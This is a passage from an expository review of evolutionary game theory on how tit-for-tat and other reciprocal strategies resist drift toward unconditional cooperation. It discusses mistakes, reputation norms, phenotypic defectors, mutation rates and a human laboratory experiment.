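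Without mistakes, the strategies that sustain full cooperation are the same as in the simultaneous game. With mistakes, all of them must randomise. They form a narrow range from generous tit-for-tat to a partly random strategy called stochastic firm-but-fair. After mutual defection, a player must cooperate with an exact probability that depends on b, c and the error rate. Like other equilibrium strategies that randomise, these strategies tie with mutants that always choose one of the two moves, so none is evolutionarily stable.

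In simulations with b = 3c and mistakes in 2 percent of moves, cooperative players tended to randomise after mutual defection, cooperating about two thirds of the time. Park and colleagues found that cooperation still evolved when players took turns, but often reached a lower level than when they moved simultaneously. The difference was smaller than the lack of a stable strategy might suggest, because a strategy may last a long time even if mutants can enter by drift.

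### Longer memory and degrees of cooperation

Remembering more of the partner's moves does not solve the problem of reactive strategies. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied players who respond to the partner's last n moves. They proved that a player facing such a partner can do as well as possible by considering only its own last n moves, because the partner reacts to nothing else. Against a resident of this kind, some mutant that ignores its partner's moves therefore does at least as well as another resident would.

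Glynatsi and colleagues also determined how forgiving these players can be without encouraging deliberate defection in an endless donation game without mistakes. For players who only count the partner's defections in the last n rounds, each defection must lower the probability of cooperation by at least c/(nb). Generous tit-for-tat is the case n = 1, where a player may cooperate after a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 2, a player may cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two.

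Tit-for-two-tats exceeds the first limit, so players who alternate between cooperating and defecting can exploit it. Strategies within the limits did well in the simulations, but like all nice strategies, they tie with always-cooperate when nobody makes mistakes.

Simulations in *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the problem may be worse when cooperation comes in degrees. Players took turns transferring any part of an endowment to a partner, who received double the amount. Each strategy set an opening transfer and a response to the partner's most recent transfer. Cooperative players who answered a transfer with a somewhat larger one often spread at first. Once everyone was giving nearly the maximum, it hardly mattered how much a player would have raised a small transfer, so this part of the strategy drifted.

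A small amount of drift was enough for what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity to invade. An ambiguous player gives more than it received if the partner gave little, and less if the partner gave a lot. Players who always returned less than they received in turn replaced the ambiguous players, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation survived under a wide range of conditions if ambiguous strategies could not arise by mutation, but never lasted if they could, whether pairs met 100 or 1,000 times.

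Efferson and colleagues repeated the simulations with players who sometimes transferred, by mistake, a different amount from the one their strategy required. These mistakes alone did not sustain cooperation. When groups also competed with each other, cooperation persisted under many conditions, and under more of them when players made mistakes.

This is evidence against relying on mistakes alone, but the simulated players responded only to the partner's last transfer. None could take account of its own last move, as win-stay, lose-shift does, or keep a record of standing. The simulations do not show whether strategies that do either would also fail when cooperation comes in degrees.

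### Reputations and random cooperators

The same difficulty arises among people who rarely meet twice and decide whom to help by reputation. A social norm specifies whom to help and how to judge others who help or refuse. Most cooperative norms require people to help those in good standing and refuse those in bad standing. A population can maintain such a norm only if its members treat people who follow the norm better than those who help everyone or help at random.

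*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that this is impossible if people form their opinions independently. Suppose Alice helps Bob because she thinks well of him, and Charlie is watching. If Charlie's opinion of Bob is independent of Alice's, he cannot tell whether she followed the norm. To him, she looks like someone who helps a certain share of people at random. A mutant who helps at random, at the same rate as everyone else, therefore gets the same treatment and payoff. This holds however common such mutants become, as long as the population contains only them and the residents.

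The mathematics resembles that of reactive strategies. The chance that others help a mutant rises linearly with the share of people the mutant helps. If the slope is Pᵦ, each act of help returns bPᵦ and costs c. Helping everyone is best if bPᵦ > c, helping nobody is best if bPᵦ < c, and all strategies tie if bPᵦ = c. So discriminating between good and bad recipients is never strictly better than both extremes.

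Discrimination can pay once people's opinions tend to agree, because Alice's view of Bob then tells her something about how others will judge her. How much agreement arises depends partly on the norm. Murase and Hilbe compared two norms in a population of 100 where everyone saw every act but made separate errors in 2 percent of judgements:

- Simple Standing condemns only those who refuse help to someone in good standing. If one person thought well of somebody, another did too with a probability of about 98 percent. With rare errors, the norm is stable if b is between about one and two times c. Above that range, even helping people one thinks badly of is worthwhile, since other observers may think well of them.
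- Stern Judging also condemns those who help someone in bad standing. One disagreement therefore leads to more, because an act that looks right to one observer looks wrong to another. The probability of agreement fell to 50 percent, and the norm was unstable for every ratio of b to c.

Gossip can bring opinions closer together, and enough of it makes Stern Judging stable as well.

If everyone has the same opinion of each person, errors no longer cause disagreement. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives when a norm is stable in that case, for any error rate. Helping lowers a person's payoff by c but can improve their reputation. For the norm to be stable, the expected gain from a better reputation must exceed c where the norm requires help and be less than c where it requires refusal.

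For both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, this gives

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the chance of assigning the wrong reputation, μₑ the chance that intended help fails, and ε the chance that observers take a refusal for help. If all three are 1 percent, b has to be at least 1.04 times c. If all three are 10 percent, it has to be at least 1.54 times c.

Under some norms, helpers gain exactly as much from helping as they give up, in every situation. Under one of these norms, Generous Scoring, people always approve of help and sometimes forgive a refusal, much as players of generous tit-for-tat do. Everyone then earns the same, so people who help indiscriminately can spread by drift.

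Stern Judging and Simple Standing have the same threshold, but unconditional cooperators are at a greater disadvantage under Stern Judging. Suppose b = 3c and the only errors are wrong reputations in 1 percent of judgements, so that one recipient in a hundred is in bad standing. Under Simple Standing, someone who helps that recipient wastes c, which lowers their average payoff by about 0.5 percent. Under Stern Judging, they also damage their own reputation, which raises the loss to about 2 percent. As with contrite tit-for-tat, selection against indiscriminate help is this weak because only mistakes create occasions for refusing help.

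## How lasting differences between individuals protect tit-for-tat

In a cooperative population, some defection comes from mistakes and some from individuals who are too young, ill or hungry to help anyone, whatever strategy they have inherited. Biologists call these individuals phenotypic defectors because their condition, not their genes, makes them defect. Selection among strategies cannot remove them, since carriers of every strategy can fall ill or go hungry. Tit-for-tat players therefore meet defectors in every generation and keep using their ability to retaliate.

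### How phenotypic defectors break the tie

Suppose a share d of players are phenotypic defectors and everyone else plays either tit-for-tat or always-cooperate without mistakes. As with inherited defectors, tit-for-tat then scores 9d more per match than always-cooperate. This lead stays the same however common always-cooperate becomes among the able players.

In a tit-for-tat population, an able player who inherits always-defect still does worse than tit-for-tat as long as d is below 16/17. The defector averages 14(1 − d) + 10d, while tit-for-tat averages 30(1 − d) + 9d. If tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect are the only strategies, tit-for-tat is therefore an ESS in Maynard Smith's strict sense for any d between zero and 16/17.

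Defectors produced by rare mutation protect tit-for-tat much less, because their lines soon die out. Phenotypic defectors may also leave few offspring, but some offspring of healthy parents become phenotypic defectors and replace them.

At d = 5 percent, always-cooperate scores about 1.5 percent less than tit-for-tat. In a population of 100, the chance that a single unconditional cooperator's descendants reach the 4/9 threshold therefore falls from 1 in 45 to about 1 in 64. In a population of 1,000, it falls from 1 in 445 to about 1 in 55,000. As with contrite tit-for-tat, a small advantage stops drift only if the population is large.

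In *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) added phenotypic defectors, individuals who never help, to a model of indirect reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, individuals help others according to their reputations. The model measured reputation with an image score, which rises each time an individual helps and falls each time it refuses. When phenotypic defectors are present, selective helpers keep an advantage over those who help everyone, because they don't waste help on the defectors.

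That model has a weakness unrelated to drift. Someone who refuses to help a defector loses points, just as the defector did. *A tale of two defectors* showed that when errors occur, indirect reciprocity can be supported by judging people by their standing but not by image scoring.

Two studies from 2001 applied the idea to direct reciprocity, where this difficulty does not arise because partners remember each other. In *Heterogeneity stabilizes reciprocal altruism interactions*, Fishman, Lotem and Stone divided the population into high-quality individuals, who are able to cooperate, and low-quality ones, who are not. They found that a population can be stable if low-quality individuals defect and high-quality ones play unmodified tit-for-tat. In *The importance of phenotypic defectors in stabilizing reciprocal altruism*, Tom Sherratt and Gilbert Roberts likewise found that individuals who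 cannot cooperate can stop reciprocators from drifting into unconditional cooperation.

### When players also make mistakes

In a tit-for-tat population, mistakes at rate e per move favour always-cooperate by about 63e per match. Tit-for-tat therefore keeps its lead only if

9d > 63e(1 − d),

or roughly d > 7e when both are small. With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, about 7 percent of the population must be unable to cooperate.

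This rule holds only for rare mistakes, because the figure of 63e ignores matches with several of them. The next table compares it with an exact calculation in which phenotypic defectors never cooperate, even by accident:

| Mistakes per move | Share needed by the rule 7e | Share actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| **1%** | 7% | 6.4% |
| **5%** | 35% | 18% |
| **12.5%** | 88% | 18% |

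When mistakes are frequent, each one does less damage, because the next mistake often ends the feud that the last one started. The required share peaks at about 19 percent, when players make mistakes in roughly 8 percent of moves.

Tit-for-tat does not have to keep a lead for the population to stay closed to inherited defection. If d is below 7e, always-cooperate spreads, but only up to a point. With a share a of unconditional cooperators among the able players, the earlier condition for a balance between the two strategies becomes

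63e(1 − a) = 18e·a + 9d,

if d is small. This gives a = 7/9 − d/(9e), which is below 4/9 when d is more than 3e. With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, phenotypic defectors need to make up only about 3 percent of the population to keep other defectors out, although chance could still carry a small population over the threshold.

Tit-for-two-tats is a tougher rival to tit-for-tat than always-cooperate is. It forgives single mistakes, as always-cooperate does, but earns only 0.9 less than tit-for-tat from a permanent defector. Phenotypic defectors select strongly for retaliation, but only weakly for retaliating after the first defection instead of the second. At e = 0.01, tit-for-tat outscores tit-for-two-tats only if about 40 percent of the population cannot cooperate.

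### Why the inability has to last

Tit-for-tat benefits from retaliating against only some kinds of defector that might invade. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, André (2010) considers the unpredictability of these invaders the central difficulty in explaining reciprocity.

We can calculate how long phenotypic defectors must remain unable to cooperate to protect tit-for-tat. Suppose a partner starts out unable to cooperate, recovers with probability g before each later round, and then plays tit-for-tat. An unconditional cooperator earns nothing until the partner recovers and 30 from then on. A tit-for-tat player earns 1 a round while it retaliates, but if the partner recovers after the second round, both keep defecting because each copies the other's last move.

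Leaving out the first round, in which both strategies earn nothing, tit-for-tat does better if

26.3g + 10(1 − g) > 30g/(0.1 + 0.9g),

which requires g to be below about 5.4 percent. The inability must therefore last about 19 rounds on average, nearly twice the average length of a match. An animal that goes hungry for a night, in a partnership that lasts for months, would not protect tit-for-tat.

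André objects more broadly that most models of reciprocity assume stable social types, such as defectors and reciprocators. They limit the available strategies so that a partner's past behaviour always predicts its future behaviour. Phenotypic defectors are one such type, included by assumption. Building on work by Olof Leimar, he proposes payoffs that change over time instead. Reciprocal cooperation with a given partner is sometimes worthwhile for a player and sometimes not. Only the player knows which, and this can change at any time. A defection then signals that the partner currently has little to gain from cooperating, so it makes sense to respond to it. André found that reciprocity can be stable under these conditions without restricting players to fixed types.

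Even with phenotypic defectors in the population, most of a strategy's instructions go unused. These players defect in every round, so they never test how a strategy responds to a partner who cooperates first and defects later. A mutant could play tit-for-tat with anyone who defected in the first round and cooperate unconditionally with everyone else. Among tit-for-tat players and phenotypic defectors, it would make the same moves as tit-for-tat and earn the same payoff, so it could spread by drift.

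A player who cooperates once and then always defects earns 3 + 45 = 48 from this mutant but only 15.6 from tit-for-tat. That player has an advantage when the mutant makes up more than 4/9 of the able players, the same threshold as for an unconditional defector among unconditional cooperators. Phenotypic defectors therefore block the route through always-cooperate but not a very similar one.

Mistakes put tit-for-tat at a further disadvantage, because the mutant forgives nearly all of them and still retaliates against permanent defectors. The mutant then earns more than tit-for-tat for any value of d. The 7e rule therefore covers only when tit-for-tat can beat always-cooperate, and not whether it can beat other rivals. The stability results of 2001 likewise depend on which alternatives the models allow. If some individuals permanently lost the ability to cooperate partway through a match,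 players would follow more of the instructions that otherwise go unused.

### Variety from mutation

Frequent mutation can also keep defectors present. In the simulations in *Whence tit-for-tat?*, drift among strategies with the same behaviour was the key to tit-for-tat's temporary dominance. The paper concluded that tit-for-tat could matter in nature under several conditions, one of which is that defectors appear with moderate frequency.

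*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* shows how much the frequency of mutation matters. Players in an endless donation game either copied others who did well or, with probability u, switched to a random strategy. In the simplest version, the strategies were always-defect, always-cooperate and a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten. Cooperators gave up 70 percent of what their partners gained, which made cooperation hard to sustain.

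In a population of 100, players cooperated about 90 percent of the time when the mutation rate u was between roughly 2.5 and 6 percent. When u was below 0.4 percent, almost everyone defected almost all the time. Mutation helped cooperation by repeatedly introducing small groups of reciprocators into populations of defectors. It also kept a few defectors in populations of reciprocators, which gave generous tit-for-tat a strict advantage over always-cooperate. Mixed communities of cooperators were therefore more resilient than uniform ones.

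The role of unconditional cooperators was tested in simulations by replacing always-cooperate with a second copy of always-defect. Cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Removing the most cooperative strategy increased cooperation, which is strong evidence that drift towards always-cooperate had caused the collapse.

Another version of the model comes closer to including phenotypic defectors. Each player sometimes used a random strategy instead of its inherited one, and others could not inherit the random strategy. Cooperation still rose, but by less, sometimes much less. The result shows that variety can help even when it is not heritable. It does not measure the effect of permanent defectors, because players using a random strategy did not always defect.

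### Does mutation only add cooperators?

Frequent mutation keeps some cooperators in a population even if selection opposes them, so a higher level of cooperation is not enough to show that selection favours it. Spichtig and Egas (2019), in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, show this with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection always yields a higher payoff. When they raised the mutation rate from 0.1 to 10 percent, cooperation rose from 0.05 to 5.8 percent of moves. In a three-round game with all 128 deterministic strategies, cooperation reached 18 percent at the higher mutation rate, although always-defect still had the highest payoff.

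They therefore ask whether any strategy earns more than always-defect, and they distinguish two ways mutation can make this happen. The direct effect comes from playing against new mutants before selection has acted on them, and the indirect effect comes from playing against the mutants' descendants.

This distinction bears on a 2004 result by John McNamara, Zoltan Barta and Alasdair Houston, who studied a game with a fixed, known number of rounds. Each strategy set the round in which a player would stop cooperating, and the first defection ended the game. Players stopped almost at once when mutation was rare, but cooperated for longer when it was frequent, because a player who keeps cooperating benefits from partners who also happen to do so.

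Spichtig and Egas reproduced the pattern with strategies that play tit-for-tat for x rounds and then defect. If all values of x are equally common among new mutants in a game of r rounds, the best reply to those mutants is the largest x for which

(r + 1 − x)(R − P) > T − S.

With the standard payoffs, this gives x = 8 in a ten-round game. A direct effect helps cooperation here, but only because every mutant is either some kind of reciprocator or an unconditional defector.

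The direct effect on cooperation disappears if mutation produces every deterministic strategy equally often. New mutants then cooperate half the time on average, whatever their partner has done, and always-defect earns the most from them. Spichtig and Egas found that indirect effects could still cause periods of greater cooperation, but only when the payoff for mutual defection was below the standard P = 1. The strategy that spread in those periods cooperated once and then defected, exploiting players who responded to its opening move. Spichtig and Egas consider the 2004 result a special case.

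Their objection is weaker against the 2023 simulations in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. If players chose at random among all strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, they would cooperate exactly half the time. As the mutation rate u fell from 1, cooperation dropped towards zero, then rose to almost 100 percent. Mutation alone cannot produce either change, so selection must have favoured cooperation at the intermediate rates.

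Comparing strategies with always-defect also leaves aside the question of whether variety protects tit-for-tat from always-cooperate. It can do so even when always-defect profits most from the mutants. Against new mutants drawn equally from all deterministic strategies, with w = 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Strategy | Expected payoff against a random mutant |
|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 15 |
| **TFT** | 21.75 |
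| **ALLD** | 30 |

Against a partner who plays randomly, tit-for-tat scores 6.75 more than always-cooperate because it copies the partner's moves and so defects half the time. In a tit-for-tat population, the two strategies would otherwise score the same, so this difference favours tit-for-tat. Always-defect stays rare because it earns so little against tit-for-tat.

### Do people defect often enough?

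An experiment with human players gives some idea of how many permanent defectors a population might contain. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated donation games on computers. After each round, another followed with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one. Cooperation gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times what it cost the cooperator. In the treatment with the highest benefit, the experimenters also tried error rates of 1/16 and zero.

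They then estimated which of twenty strategies best explained each treatment's last four matches. The next table sets the estimated share of unconditional defectors beside the share that tit-for-tat would need in order to outscore always-cooperate if everyone else played tit-for-tat. The required shares follow from the payoffs, the error rate and the chance of another round:

| Benefit relative to cost | Error rate | Defectors needed | Defectors estimated |
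|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 1/8 | none | 29% |
| **2** | 1/8 | 11% | 17% |
| **2.5** | 1/8 | 21% | 14% |
| **4** | 1/8 | 40% | 23% |
| **4** | 1/16 | 37% | 5% |
| **4** | 0 | any | 7% |

There were enough defectors to protect tit-for-tat when cooperation brought a small benefit, but too few in the noisy treatments where it brought a larger one. Tit-for-tat players lose more from feuds when the benefit is higher, so tit-for-tat needs more defectors to offset the loss.

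Tit-for-tat did better against the real mixture of strategies than these figures would lead us to expect. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn against the estimated population, and tit-for-tat beat always-cooperate in all four treatments with an error rate of 1/8. At the highest benefit, tit-for-tat earned 29.0 per match and always-cooperate earned 28.1. Only 7 percent of that population played tit-for-tat, and many of the others tolerated a first defection, so retaliating against a mistake was less likely to start a cycle of retaliation.

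Tolerating a first defection was a better choice than tit-for-tat. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the most successful strategy in use always waited for a second defection before retaliating. At the highest benefit, this strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which scored 29.7. Players in these treatments cooperated again after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time, compared with 42 percent when there were no errors. The defectors in this population therefore gave players a reason to retaliate, but not immediately.

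It is also doubtful that these players resemble phenotypic defectors. Everyone in a session had the same payoffs and was able to cooperate. In the three treatments with cooperative equilibria, between 9 and 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the persistence of defection mainly to incomplete learning. Someone who expects everyone to defect has no reason to try cooperating, and so may never discover that cooperating would earn them more. More experience might change such players' minds, but it would not remove the illness or hunger that keeps a phenotypic defector from cooperating.

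A laboratory sample cannot show what happens over generations. The participants met about ten partners in a ninety-minute session, and their points were exchanged for dollars and had no effect on how many offspring they had. They brought habits from outside the laboratory and could change strategy at any time, so the estimated shares do not reflect selection in this game or measure mutation. The experiment shows that a human population can contain many persistent defectors for a short while. In natural populations, whether enough individuals in each generation are unable to cooperate, and whether that inability lasts long enough, depends on health, age and resources.
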